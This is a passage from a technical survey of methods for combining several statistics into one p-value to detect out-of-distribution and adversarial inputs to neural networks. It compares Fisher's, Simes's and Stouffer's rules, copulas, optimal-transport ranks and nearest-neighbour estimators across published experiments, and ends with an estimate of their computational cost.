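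The error grows with the number of statistics. With eight independent statistics, 99% of normal inputs have a joint tail of 0.05 or less. The error also depends on how the statistics are related. The joint tail is a valid p-value when two statistics are identical. But it is 0 for every normal input when two continuous statistics always move in exactly opposite directions.

A detector can correct the error by lowering the threshold, which for two independent statistics would have to be 0.0087 instead of 0.05.

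Counting also requires far more data with each added statistic. With 800 normal images and two independent statistics, only about two images would exceed the 95th percentile on both. With eight independent statistics, the expected share is 0.05^8, or about 4 in 100 billion, which no calibration set could measure. This is a good reason to combine no more than two statistics this way.

### Joint distribution functions and copulas

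Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, use the opposite corner of the distribution. Their joint distribution function is the probability that all scores are at most as large as observed:

F(t₁, …, t_d) = P(T₁ ≤ t₁, …, T_d ≤ t_d), for normal inputs.

The detector raises an alarm when F exceeds a threshold. For a single continuous score, this is the same as flagging small p-values, since the p-value is 1 − F. With several scores, F can't exceed the lowest of their individual percentiles, so every score must be fairly high to raise an alarm.

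For two independent scores at a 5% false positive rate, a test on the distribution function F flags inputs with F above 0.70, and a test on the joint tail flags inputs with a tail probability below 0.0087. An input at the 99.99th percentile on one score and the median on the other has F = 0.50 and a joint tail of 0.00005, so only the joint tail test flags it. The distribution function therefore suits anomalies that raise every score, while the joint tail can also detect those that raise only one.

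For two independent scores, a threshold of 0.95 on F would give a false positive rate of only 0.13%, not 5%. As with the joint tail, the threshold has to be set from normal data.

Novello and colleagues estimate F in two ways. One is to count the calibration images whose scores are all at most as large. The other uses a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one:

F(t₁, …, t_d) = C(F₁(t₁), …, F_d(t_d)),

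where F_i is the distribution function of the i-th score. They fit each F_i from a standard family, such as the Gaussian or the beta, and then fit the copula C, which describes only the dependence.

The Gumbel copula, for example, has one parameter θ and for two scores is

C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)).

With θ = 1, F equals u · v, its value when the scores are independent. As θ grows, F approaches the smaller of u and v, its value when the scores always rise together. For an input at the 90th percentile on both scores, F is 0.81 under independence, 0.86 with θ = 2 and 0.90 under complete dependence.

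A copula gives smooth estimates even where there are no images to count, but their accuracy depends on the chosen family. The Gumbel copula belongs to the Archimedean family, which Novello and colleagues name as one of the most common choices. In its basic one-parameter form, the Gumbel copula assigns the same dependence to every pair of scores. This describes a network's layers poorly, since neighbouring layers resemble each other more than distant ones.

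The assumption made little difference in Novello and colleagues' experiments, which combined up to four scores at a time on three image collections. The AUROCs from counting and from copulas never differed by more than 1.4 percentage points. But their scores came mostly from different detection methods, not from a series of layers, and counting still works reasonably well with so few scores.

### Optimal-transport ranks

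Another approach extends ranks to vectors. To rank n numbers, one sorts them and assigns the ranks 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. Matching the numbers to these values so that the total squared distance is as small as possible gives the same ranks. This matching is called optimal transport and, unlike sorting, also works in several dimensions.

In *Optimal Transport-based Conformal Prediction*, Thurin, Nadjahi and Boyer (2025) create n reference vectors with lengths 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 and random directions. They match each calibration vector to one reference vector to minimise the total squared distance. Each calibration vector's rank is the length of its reference vector. Calibration vectors in the middle of the cloud tend to get ranks near 0 and those at its edge ranks near 1, whatever the shape of the cloud.

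Solving the matching problem gives an offset ψ(U) for every reference vector U. The method assigns a new vector s, which was not part of the matching, to the reference vector with the largest U·s − ψ(U). For calibration vectors, this rule reproduces the original matching.

The calibration vectors have exactly the ranks 1/n, …, 1 by construction, but this guarantees nothing about the rank of a new normal vector, which did not influence the matching. Thurin and colleagues therefore split the calibration set in two, fit the matching on the first part, and compare the new vector's rank with the ranks of the vectors in the second part. Neither the new vector nor the vectors in the second part influenced the matching, so they are exchangeable if the input is normal.

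The result is a conformal p-value, so it is valid even if the matching fits the data poorly. Ties are common because every new vector receives one of a limited number of ranks. They make the p-value larger than necessary but do not invalidate it.

Thurin and colleagues built the method to produce sets of plausible predictions, not to detect anomalies. In a simulation with two-dimensional prediction errors drawn from a mixture of Gaussians, their regions were smaller than ellipses or rectangles designed for the same 90% coverage. An anomaly detector would benefit too, since a smaller region of accepted vectors leaves less room for anomalies.

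Splitting the data also restores validity for the other joint estimators. A detector can take aK-LPE's neighbours from one half of the normal vectors and rank the new vector's average distance to them among the average distances for the other half. It can also fit a copula on one half and rank the new vector's value of F among the values for the other half. The false alarm guarantee then holds even if the density estimate or the copula is badly wrong, though the detection rate may fall.

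Averaging p-values over many random splits avoids depending on a single split but weakens the guarantee. Twice the average of valid p-values is always valid, so using the average itself can at most double the false alarm rate. This bound does not apply to JTLA's average over bootstrap samples, because the individual estimates are not exactly valid.

Once a detector ranks its final score against scores from fresh normal data, joint estimation controls false alarms no better than MaSF's combination of p-values. The two approaches then differ only in which vectors they treat as equally unusual.

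### Rescaling a statistic changes the answer

Taking the logarithm of a statistic doesn't change its ranking p-value but can greatly change its density-based p-value. Suppose a statistic T has an exponential distribution with mean 1 on normal inputs. Its density is highest at 0 and falls steadily, so only large values count as unusual. The density of ln T is highest at T = 1 and falls on both sides, so very small values of T also count as unusual.

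| Observed T | Density-based p-value using T | Density-based p-value using ln T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.041 |

At a 5% false positive rate, the detector accepts a value of 0.01 on the original scale but flags it on the logarithmic scale. Both tests are valid, but they differ because anomalies that are uniform in T are not uniform in ln T, so changing the scale changes the guess about what anomalies look like. Zhao and Saligrama's likelihood-ratio definition avoids this problem if the designer can specify f₁, because rescaling multiplies both densities by the same factor.

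Converting every statistic to a p-value before estimating the density would make the density reflect only the dependence between the statistics, because p-values are uniform. For a single statistic, the density would be flat and every input would tie. The same would happen with several statistics if they were independent, so an input with a p-value of 0.0001 on all of them would have the same density as any other.

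A better choice is to convert the p-values to Gaussian scores, as Stouffer's rule does. This gives the statistics distributions of the same shape and removes the effect of their original scales, but it still relies on a guess about what anomalies look like.

Multiplying a statistic by a constant does not change the true joint p-value, but it can change the estimate from aK-LPE. As in a raw sum, a statistic with a much larger spread than the others dominates the distances. Under the theorem, this effect vanishes with unlimited data, but it can be severe with hundreds of vectors. Zhao and Saligrama rescaled their high-dimensional data to lie between 0 and 1, and they suggest the Mahalanobis distance as another option.

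### Inputs that look unusually typical

In the Gaussian example with correlation 0.9, the vectors (−2, −2) and (2, 2) have the same density-based p-value. But if larger statistics mean a more unusual input, an input that scores (−2, −2) looks more typical than nearly all normal inputs, so it seems wrong to flag it.

Whether this happens depends on the distribution of the statistic. If its density is highest at 0, as in the exponential example, low values never count as unusual. But a squared Mahalanobis distance over 512 Gaussian features has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of 32. An image with a squared distance of 400 is closer to its class mean than almost every normal image, so the density of the statistic at 400 is very low.

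Novello and colleagues rule out such alarms by requiring their detectors to be monotonic, which means that raising one score while the others stay the same can never turn an alarm off. Their version of optimal-transport ranks uses only reference vectors with positive coordinates, so a vector ranks higher for being large, not merely for being far from the centre. They then enlarge the accepted region until it meets the requirement.

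Sensitivity in both directions reduces power. In the earlier example where eight independent Gaussian statistics all shift upwards by 1 standard deviation, Stouffer's rule detects 88% of anomalies at a 5% false positive rate. The joint p-value detects 48%, even with the density known exactly, because many of its false alarms are on vectors that no such anomaly would produce. If only one of the eight statistics shifts, by 2 standard deviations, the joint p-value detects 24%, compared with 34% for Simes's rule and 17% for Stouffer's.

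Some anomalies do look too typical, as Cintas and colleagues' altered pictures of clothing did at the sixth layer of the autoencoder. A monotonic detector does worse than chance on such scores, but a density-based detector could use them if they were low enough to be rare among normal inputs.

### How many vectors the estimate needs

Neighbour distances reflect the density at a point only if the neighbours are close to it, and in many dimensions they are not. Suppose that 800 normal vectors are spread evenly over a cube. With two statistics, a smaller cube that contains 15 of them has sides 14% as long as those of the full cube. With eight statistics, its sides are 61% as long, so the estimate of local density is an average over more than half the range of every statistic. It would take about 120 million vectors to bring the sides down to 14% with eight statistics.

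The same problem appears in the proof of Qian and colleagues (2015), where one part of the error shrinks only as (k/n)^(1/d), where n is the number of vectors in a block. To halve this part of the error, k/n must fall by a factor of 4 with two statistics and 256 with eight.

Comparing an image with each class separately makes the shortage worse. If a network had a thousand classes and the detector stored 50 normal images of each, the n^0.4 formula would give k = 5. Five of 50 evenly spread vectors would occupy a cube with sides 75% as long as the full range.

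These figures are pessimistic for a network whose layers are strongly correlated, because the vectors then lie close to a lower-dimensional surface. Zhao and Saligrama show that the surface's dimension replaces d in their error bound if the detector measures distances along the surface instead of in a straight line. But measuring distances this way requires enough vectors to trace the surface.

Limiting the number of statistics is simpler. Novello and colleagues chose from 28 scores and found that combining more than four did not seem to improve the AUROC and sometimes lowered it. The difficulty of estimating a joint distribution may explain this, but so could redundant or uninformative scores.

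## What combination gains in detection accuracy

Combining statistics can raise a detector's average detection rate, its detection rate on the hardest kind of anomaly, or both. Suppose one kind of anomaly raises T1 by 3 standard deviations, another raises T2 by 3, and the two statistics are independent and Gaussian on normal inputs. At a 5% false positive rate, a test on T1 alone detects 91% of the first kind and 5% of the second. Simes's rule, applied to both statistics, detects 86% of each. If the two kinds are equally common, the combination raises the average detection rate from 48% to 86% and the worst case from 5% to 86%. For an operator who meets only the first kind, however, it lowers the detection rate from 91% to 86%.

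In experiments, the worst case is a detector's lowest result across the collections of anomalies tested. It doesn't guarantee how the detector will perform on other anomalies, but it shows how much performance depends on the kind of anomaly.

### More layers

The largest reported gain from using many layers comes from MaSF. Haroush and colleagues tested it in 18 cases, using pre-trained ResNet and DenseNet classifiers for three image collections and giving each classifier OOD images from three others. With all layers, MaSF detected 96.4% of OOD images on average at 5% false positives. When they dropped the Fisher step and ran the detector on one layer at a time, the best layer detected 64.7%, and the standard deviation over the 18 cases rose from 4.7 to 21.5 points.

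This comparison probably overstates the benefit, because Haroush and colleagues tried only three places, all at the end of the network: just before the final averaging of each channel, just after it, and at the logits. MaSF relies on the largest response in each channel, and after the averaging each channel has only one number, so there is no maximum to take. A layer in the middle of the network might have done better, but the operator would still have to know which layer to choose, and the best one differs between kinds of anomaly.

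Magesh and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance, a statistic that suits the end of the network better. They compared detection from the penultimate layer alone with detection from several layers, whose p-values they combined with their corrected version of Simes's rule. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and the table gives detection rates at a 10% false positive rate. iSUN, like LSUN, contains images of scenes.

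| OOD images | ResNet, one layer | ResNet, five layers | DenseNet, one layer | DenseNet, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 82.8% | 87.9% | 93.0% | 93.2% |
| ImageNet | 85.5% | 96.9% | 82.8% | 95.2% |
| LSUN | 91.0% | 98.1% | 84.1% | 96.4% |
| iSUN | 90.0% | 97.2% | 83.2% | 95.3% |

The extra layers added between 7 and 12 points on ImageNet, LSUN and iSUN. On house numbers they added 5 points for ResNet and almost nothing for DenseNet. DenseNet already did well on house numbers, so its worst result across the four collections still rose by ten points. Results are similar in every column for ImageNet, LSUN and iSUN, so the four collections may represent only about two kinds of anomaly.

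For adversarial inputs, the evidence comes from JTLA, which Raghuram and colleagues tested on standard attacks designed to fool the classifier but not the detector. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly changes the pixels to increase the classifier's error, while keeping each pixel within a set distance of its original value. Here that distance was 1/255 of the brightness range, which is one brightness level in an ordinary digital image. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) searches for the smallest overall change that alters the prediction.

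The two networks were the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 and a smaller network for house numbers, with two convolutional and three fully connected layers. JTLA takes eight representations from the ResNet-34 and six from the smaller network. The table shows average precision when JTLA uses Fisher's rule to combine the p-values from either the last few representations or all of them.

| Representations used | SVHN, PGD | SVHN, CW | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, CW |
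|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last (logits) | 0.635 | 0.914 | 0.740 | 0.966 |
| Last two | 0.644 | 0.921 | 0.741 | 0.969 |
| Last three | 0.685 | 0.939 | 0.747 | 0.966 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.963 | 0.771 | 0.966 |

Combining statistics improved detection most in the hardest case, PGD on house numbers. About half of that gain came from the three earliest representations (the image and the outputs of the two convolutional layers). For CW on CIFAR-10, the logits alone worked as well as all the representations combined.

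Raghuram and colleagues explain this last result by noting that the attack works on the logits and so leaves its clearest traces there. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same attack on the house-number network left useful evidence in other layers. The house-number classifier is also less accurate than the CIFAR-10 classifier (89.4% against 95.5% on their test images), so its logits for normal images may be less regular and less useful for detection. There was also less room for improvement on CIFAR-10, where average precision started at 0.966.

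In these experiments, using every representation never lowered average precision by more than 0.003. Adding layers can reduce accuracy more when the anomalies resemble the training data and only the last layers respond to them, as Haroush and colleagues found with CIFAR-100 photographs.

When MaSF kept only a random 10% of the channels, its average detection rate fell by 1.2 points, but its lowest rate among the 18 cases fell by 2.9 points, from 83.7% to 80.8%.

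### Different types of statistic

Extra layers repeat the same measurement at different depths. The statistic vector can also include measurements of different properties, since an anomaly that looks ordinary by one measure may still look unusual by another.

Magesh and colleagues combined Mahalanobis distances, Gram deviations and the energy score, for a total of eleven statistics for ResNet and nine for DenseNet. The table shows the lowest and highest detection rates across the same four OOD collections, again for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and at a 10% false positive rate.

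| Detector | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer | 82.8–91.0% | 82.8–93.0% |
| Gram, summed over layers | 92.3–96.0% | 80.0–90.0% |
| Energy | 73.2–81.2% | 42.4–96.9% |
| All statistics combined | 97.0–98.0% | 94.6–97.8% |

On ResNet, the Gram deviations were the best single type, and combining all the types raised the average over the four collections by 2.6 points and the worst case by 4.7. On DenseNet, the Mahalanobis distance had the best average, and the combination raised the average by 10.7 points and the worst case by 11.8. An operator who had chosen the Gram deviations based on their ResNet results would have detected as few as 80.0% of OOD images after switching to DenseNet.

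The improvement came from the variety of statistics rather than the formula for combining them. When Magesh and colleagues applied their test to the Gram deviations alone, the results were within half a point of those from summing the deviations, for both networks and all four collections. A formula adds little when the statistics are of the same type, already share a scale and tend to respond to the same anomalies.

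Adding a weak statistic sometimes made detection worse. On DenseNet, the Gram deviations were poor at detecting ImageNet photographs, and adding them to the Mahalanobis distances lowered the detection rate from 95.2% to 92.8%. The largest loss occurred when a DenseNet trained on house numbers was given CIFAR-10 photographs. The Mahalanobis distances from its layers detected 97.6% of them, while the full set of statistics detected 95.2%. The Gram deviations alone detected 72.8% and the energy score alone 54.1%, so including them mostly weakened the evidence from the Mahalanobis distances.

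Across the eight combinations of network and OOD collection for CIFAR-10, adding the Gram deviations to the Mahalanobis distances and the energy score raised the average detection rate only from 96.5% to 97.0%, but it raised the lowest rate from 91.9% to 94.6%. Without the Gram deviations, the lowest rate was for house numbers on ResNet, where including them raised detection to 97.1%.

A poor combination rule can also lose the benefit of using varied statistics. Magesh and colleagues compared their test with a vote, which raises an alarm if at least half of the statistics exceed their thresholds. On ResNet, the vote detected between 81.1% and 91.3% of the OOD images, and on every collection it detected fewer than the Gram deviations alone did. With eleven statistics, six must exceed their thresholds to raise an alarm, so the vote misses anomalies that are extreme in only a few respects, which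 Simes's rule was designed to detect.

### Fourteen scores on a larger classifier

The networks in those experiments have ten classes and process very small images. When Dadalto and colleagues combined fourteen scores on ImageNet in 2024, the average AUROC rose modestly, from 88.4% for the best single score (MaxCos, which uses cosine similarity) to 89.8% with Fisher's rule.

The benefit is larger when each collection is considered separately. The table compares Fisher's rule with MaxCos and ReAct, the two single scores that did best on average, and with whichever of the fourteen scores did best on that collection.

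| OOD collection | Best of the 14 scores | MaxCos | ReAct | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 78.2% | 69.6% | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| NINCO | 82.7% | 82.7% | 80.1% | 84.3% |
| Species | 88.2% | 88.2% | 87.2% | 88.7% |
| SSB-Easy | 89.9% | 89.9% | 82.3% | 91.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 92.2% | 92.2% | 90.4% | 93.0% |
| Places | 95.8% | 89.7% | 95.8% | 93.1% |
| iNaturalist | 96.6% | 96.1% | 96.6% | 95.9% |
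| Textures | 98.4% | 98.4% | 91.6% | 96.4% |

Fisher's rule beat all fourteen scores on four collections and was never more than 2.7 points behind the best. MaxCos was as much as 8.6 points behind, and ReAct as much as 7.6. An operator who knew the best score for each collection would have averaged about 90.3%, only half a point more than Fisher's rule.

Whether this counts as a better worst case depends on how "worst case" is defined. The lowest AUROC for Fisher's rule was 75.8%, on SSB-Hard, whose classes are close to ImageNet's, while RMD, a variant of the Mahalanobis score, never fell below 78.2%. But SSB-Hard is difficult for every score, and RMD did poorly where others did well, trailing MaxCos by 15.7 points on Textures. The shortfall from the best available score is therefore a better measure of the risk of choosing a bad score than the lowest AUROC is.

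Most of the gain didn't depend on p-values. Dadalto and colleagues also converted the scores to z-scores and averaged them, which gave the same AUROC as averaging the p-values, 89.3%. This simple average beat MaxCos by 0.9 points, compared with 1.4 for Fisher's rule. Combining fourteen scores that make different mistakes seems to improve on a single score under almost any sensible rule, although taking the largest p-value did worse than MaxCos alone.

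Knowing the anomalies in advance would have improved detection more than choosing a better formula. On SSB-Hard, the best group of four scores reached 79.7%, nearly four points above Fisher's rule with all fourteen. On SSB-Easy, the best group reached 92.0%, an improvement of one point. Dadalto and colleagues also found that, without such knowledge, larger groups tended to do better both on average and in the worst case.

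The comparison was repeated with small batches, to test whether three images together came from the normal distribution. For images of new classes, Fisher's rule had an AUROC of 95.7%, compared with 95.5% for MaxCos. For known classes in an unfamiliar style, such as paintings, cartoons and origami, it had 94.3%, compared with 92.2% for the best single scores. In a further test, a stream of images was gradually corrupted to see how well each score's moving average tracked the classifier's accuracy. The correlation was 0.96 for both Fisher's rule and the highest class probability, the simplest score, so combination brought no gain in that task. However, Fisher's rule avoided the need to know in advance that the simplest score would suffice there. On OOD images, that score had an average AUROC of only 83.5%.

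### Language models and generated images

Later work has applied the same methods outside image classification. In 2025, Li and colleagues used the test of Magesh and colleagues to predict when a language model would answer a question wrongly. They tried LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3, Mistral and DeepSeek-v2.5 on conversational questions from CoQA and general knowledge questions from TriviaQA.

The model answered each question twenty times. A question counted as normal if at least eighteen of the twenty answers overlapped sufficiently with a reference answer. The scores measured how much the answers differed from one another. One score, semantic entropy, groups answers with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, so it is 0 if all the answers agree and high if the model gives answers with many different meanings. Another adds up the similarity in wording between pairs of answers, and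 a third analyses a graph whose links represent similarity between answers.

Unlike the single scores, the combined test gave steady results across models and question sets. It was generally, but not always, better than them. The results for images were similar, and the main gain there was in reliability.

These scores are less varied, however, because they all measure disagreement among the same twenty answers. If a model repeats the same false answer twenty times, semantic entropy is 0 and the other scores look normal too, so no rule for combining them can detect the error. A score that measured something else, such as the model's internal activations, might help with consistent errors, but Li and colleagues avoided activations because many models don't expose them and using them can require a lot of computation.

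A single statistic can fail in a more damaging way when used to detect generated images. Zisman and Shaham show that the same statistic may be higher for fake images than for real ones with one generator, and lower with another. For example, the curvature of a generative model's probability function around an image differs between real and fake images in opposite directions for SDXL and StyleGAN2. The effect of added noise on an image's features is also unreliable, because whether real or fake images change more depends on the strength of the noise.

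Suppose fakes from one generator raise a Gaussian statistic by 2 standard deviations and fakes from another lower it by 2. At a 5% false positive rate, a test for high values detects 64% of the first kind and about 0.01% of the second, while a two-sided test detects 52% of each. Zisman and Shaham therefore use two-sided p-values before they combine the statistics. This detects somewhat fewer fakes from known generators, but it avoids missing almost all fakes from a new generator that shifts the statistic the other way.

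Their detector fits its null distribution to real images only, but it favors DINOv2 and CLIP because experience with fakes has shown that these two networks are informative. This could become a disadvantage if a future generator produced images that the two networks couldn't distinguish from real ones.

### Joint p-values compared with formulas

JTLA can process the same statistics with either a formula or aK-LPE, so the two can be compared directly. Raghuram and colleagues report the following average precision when the formulas use one p-value per representation.

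| Method | SVHN, PGD | SVHN, CW | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.739 | 0.963 | 0.773 | 0.967 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.725 | 0.959 | 0.754 | 0.962 |
| aK-LPE | 0.716 | 0.956 | 0.744 | 0.965 |

Fisher's rule was best in all four cases, and also when Raghuram and colleagues measured the partial area under the ROC curve up to a 20% false positive rate. Its lead over aK-LPE was at most 0.03. The researchers do not report how much the results varied between test runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. Adding the terms for pairs of layers changed the result for Fisher's rule by less than 0.003 and raised the result for the harmonic mean by up to 0.008.

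The result surprised Raghuram and colleagues, because Fisher's rule treats the layers as independent and the joint method, aK-LPE, doesn't. They suggest that aK-LPE had too little data. It estimates a separate distribution for each class from 500 to 5,000 images, and it needs a large sample to come close to the true p-value.

The reported results only partly support the explanation that aK-LPE was behind because of a shortage of data. The house-number detector had about 2,100 images per class on average and six statistics, while the CIFAR-10 detector had 800 images per class and eight statistics. If a shortage of data were the main problem, aK-LPE should have been further behind on CIFAR-10. It was under PGD, by 0.030 compared with 0.023 on house numbers, but under CW the gap was only 0.002 on CIFAR-10 and 0.008 on house numbers. The two networks differ in other ways, so this comparison isn't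 decisive.

Under PGD, the harmonic mean lost about two thirds as much as aK-LPE did, even though it uses the same separate p-values as Fisher's rule and estimates no joint distribution. Since the harmonic mean favours sparse evidence and Fisher's rule favours dense evidence, this loss suggests that the attacks disturbed many layers moderately.

Even a perfect estimate of the joint p-value would also be at a disadvantage when the evidence is dense. In the earlier Gaussian example, where all eight statistics rise, the exact joint p-value detects far fewer anomalies than Stouffer's rule. More data would bring aK-LPE closer to the true joint p-value, but would not necessarily make it as accurate as Fisher's rule.

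Raghuram and colleagues also conjecture that Fisher's rule detects more anomalies but raises more false alarms, while the harmonic mean is more conservative. This can't explain the results in the table, because average precision covers the whole range of thresholds and doesn't change when a detector is made more or less conservative. Fisher's rule must have ranked the altered images better relative to the normal ones.

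For JTLA's detection of PGD on CIFAR-10, including the p-values of the other classes mattered about as much as the choice between Fisher's rule and aK-LPE. Ignoring those p-values lowered average precision by 0.022 with Fisher's rule and by 0.037 with aK-LPE. Fisher's rule scored 0.030 higher than aK-LPE in the same case.

The ranking of the methods varies between experiments. Raghuram and colleagues also tested a network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with PGD attacks of varying strength. The two best detectors there were JTLA with aK-LPE and Trust, which compares an input's distance from the predicted class with its distance from the nearest other class.

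### What other joint methods achieved

Novello and colleagues obtained better results from joint distributions in 2024. They used three networks, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet. They tested each network with "near" OOD images, which resemble the training data, and "far" ones, which don't. They chose groups of up to four scores from a set of 28 and combined them by majority vote and by three joint methods: counting calibration images, a copula and optimal-transport ranks.

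The table gives the AUROC for groups that they selected by estimating how much each score contributes to a good result.

| Method | CIFAR-10 near / far | CIFAR-100 near / far | ImageNet-200 near / far | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score | 90.7 / 93.3% | 80.4 / 86.6% | 83.8 / 93.0% | 88.0% |
| Majority vote | 91.1 / 95.6% | 81.9 / 88.8% | 87.1 / 94.2% | 89.8% |
| Counting | 90.2 / 96.1% | 82.2 / 88.0% | 88.3 / 95.1% | 90.0% |
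| Copula | 90.7 / 96.7% | 81.8 / 88.4% | 88.2 / 95.1% | 90.2% |
| Optimal transport | 90.9 / 96.5% | 81.3 / 89.0% | 88.3 / 94.5% | 90.1% |

Even the vote gained 1.8 points on average over the best single score, which varied by benchmark. The three joint methods added at most another 0.4. The largest improvement, 4.5 points, was on the near images for ImageNet-200, and there was almost no improvement on the near images for CIFAR-10. When the groups were selected instead by a stepwise search that keeps the most promising ones, the joint methods beat the vote by 0.4 to 0.7 points on average.

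These results don't contradict JTLA's, because Novello and colleagues did not test Fisher's rule or any similar formula. Voting is a weaker alternative, since it records only whether each score exceeds a threshold, not by how much. Their set-up also made joint estimation easier, because they combined at most four scores, where JTLA combined six or eight statistics, and they did not divide the calibration images by class. Their methods also respond only to higher scores, so none of their false alarms come from inputs that look unusually typical.

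Selection probably helped the vote as well. Magesh and colleagues' vote did badly when it included every statistic, but Novello and colleagues could leave out scores that didn't respond. They chose the groups using half of the OOD images from each benchmark and tested on the other half. An operator who doesn't know what anomalies to expect can't choose groups this way, so the table shows what combination can achieve with good advance information.

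They therefore also tried choosing groups using substitute OOD images that didn't appear in the tests. Groups that did well on the substitutes tended to do well on the test images. For many of the groups chosen this way, no single score did at least as well on both near and far images.

### Where a supervised detector did better

Raghuram and colleagues found that JTLA detected adversarial inputs better than five other detectors in almost all cases. One of the five was the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues (2018), which learns from examples how much weight to give each layer. The five detectors did well on some combinations of network and attack and failed on others, so JTLA's advantage was again partly its consistency.

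The supervised detector did about as well as both versions of JTLA when it was trained on CW examples and tested on PGD on CIFAR-10, but it did poorly when it was trained on PGD and tested on CW. Odds, a detector that adds noise to the input and measures how the logits shift between pairs of classes, was the best against CW on CIFAR-10. Raghuram and colleagues attribute this to how closely its statistic matches the attack, since CW changes the difference between two logits. On images of house numbers, both versions of JTLA did better than Odds.

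On OOD inputs, however, the Mahalanobis detector beat JTLA. Raghuram and colleagues tried three pairings: handwritten digits with letters from notMNIST, CIFAR-10 with house numbers, and CIFAR-10 with object classes from CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis detector can train on OOD images, whereas JTLA trains only on normal ones. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers trained the Mahalanobis detector on half of the OOD classes, tested it on the other half, and added images of random pixels to the test.

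This precaution removes only part of the advantage. If a detector has learned to recognise some of the digits in photographs of house numbers, its training images already included the colours, blur and backgrounds typical of the other digits. JTLA still did better than Deep kNN and Trust, which also learn only from normal images.

Haroush and colleagues instead attribute JTLA's weaker OOD results to its reliance on nearest neighbours, because distances become less informative when a layer representation has many dimensions. JTLA reduces the number of dimensions before it searches for neighbours, which should limit this problem but may not eliminate it. Raghuram and colleagues' experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the detectors differed both in their statistics and in their access to OOD examples. Running JTLA with Mahalanobis distances in place of its neighbour counts would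 help to separate them.

The ranking changes when the Mahalanobis detector has no OOD examples to learn from. In Haroush and colleagues' 18 cases, it learned its weights from adversarial inputs instead and detected 86.1% of OOD images on average and 41.9% in its worst case, compared with 96.4% and 83.7% for MaSF. Sastry and Oore's Gram detector, which also uses many layers and learns only from normal images, detected 94.9% on average and 80.4% in its worst case.

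Other detectors outperformed MaSF in some cases. When a DenseNet trained on house numbers received CIFAR-10 photographs, the Mahalanobis detector found 97.5% of them and MaSF found 86.8%. When a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 received house numbers, the Gram detector found 89.3% and MaSF found 83.7%.

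## What the computation costs

A detector has to compute its statistics, store and search data from normal inputs, and turn the results into a p-value. The last step often takes the least computation. Novello and colleagues used graphics processors to compute their 28 scores, but an ordinary laptop processor was enough for every experiment on combining the saved scores.

### The terms of JTLA's cost

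Raghuram and colleagues give the cost of testing one input with JTLA as

O(L · (d · N^ρ + m² + B · N)),

where L is the number of layers, d the largest number of dimensions in any layer representation after dimension reduction, N the number of stored normal images, m the number of classes and B the number of bootstrap samples. The O means that the formula describes how the cost grows and leaves out constant factors.

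The term d · N^ρ is the computation needed for the neighbour search. Computing the distance between two representations takes about d multiplications, so comparing a new image with all N stored images would take about d · N. JTLA uses an approximate search that computes about N^ρ distances, where ρ is an unknown number between 0 and 1. If ρ were 0.5, a search among 5,000 images would compute about 71 distances, and a search among ten times as many images would compute about three times as many distances.

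The m² term comes from the class comparisons. At each layer, JTLA compares the neighbour counts with m + 1 sets of expected shares, and each comparison sums m terms. That makes 110 terms per layer for ten classes and about a million for a thousand.

The term B · N comes from computing the p-values. JTLA ranks each statistic among those of the normal images of one class, which takes about N comparisons over all the classes, and repeats this for each of B = 100 bootstrap samples.

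When JTLA includes layer pairs, L² replaces L, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of layers. This overstates the computation needed for the neighbour search, since only the work on p-values grows this fast, and each pair reuses the statistics of its two layers without finding new neighbours.

### What the shortcuts save

Raghuram and colleagues shrink each layer representation by multiplying it by a matrix chosen so that images keep roughly the same neighbours. In ResNet-34, this reduces the first block's output from 65,536 numbers to 580 and the last block's from 8,192 to 15. The total over all eight representations falls from 192,010 numbers to 1,610. At four bytes per number, storing the representations of 5,000 images takes 32 megabytes instead of 3.8 gigabytes.

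Choosing the reduced sizes takes some computation in advance. For each layer, Raghuram and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary. They then tried 20 sizes between that number and ten times that number, and kept the one at which a nearest-neighbour classifier made the fewest errors. With five-fold cross-validation, this takes 100 test runs per layer.

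The approximate search uses NNDescent, which links each stored image to its likely neighbours and improves the links by checking the neighbours of those neighbours. A search for a new image follows the links towards closer and closer images. The search may miss some true neighbours, which changes the statistics slightly, but the p-values remain valid if the calibration images go through the same search.

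Raghuram and colleagues also point out that computing the distribution functions in advance makes the amount of computation the p-values need independent of N. The simplest way is to sort the normal statistics of each class. Finding a new value's place among 500 sorted ones takes about nine comparisons instead of 500.

The bootstrap is unnecessary for single layers, because the share of larger values, averaged over many random redraws of a sample, is almost exactly the share in the sample itself.

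Pairs of layer values have no single sorted order, so a detector would need tables that store a count for every combination of two values. With 500 images per class, 28 pairs and 11 class comparisons, the tables could have up to 77 million entries in total.

### An estimate for one image

Suppose JTLA monitors the eight representations of ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 calibration images, 500 for each of the ten classes. The table gives the number of multiplications and comparisons for one new image, using the reduced sizes above.

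| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Running ResNet-34 itself | 1,160 million |
| Reducing the dimensions | 80 million |
| Neighbour search, exact | 8 million |
| Neighbour search, approximate, if ρ = 0.5 | 0.1 million |
| Class statistics | 0.001 million |
| p-values for single layers, with 100 bootstrap samples | 4.4 million |
| p-values for single layers, from sorted lists | 0.001 million |
| p-values for layer pairs, with 100 bootstrap samples | 31 million |
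| aK-LPE, with 100 bootstrap samples | 4.4 million |

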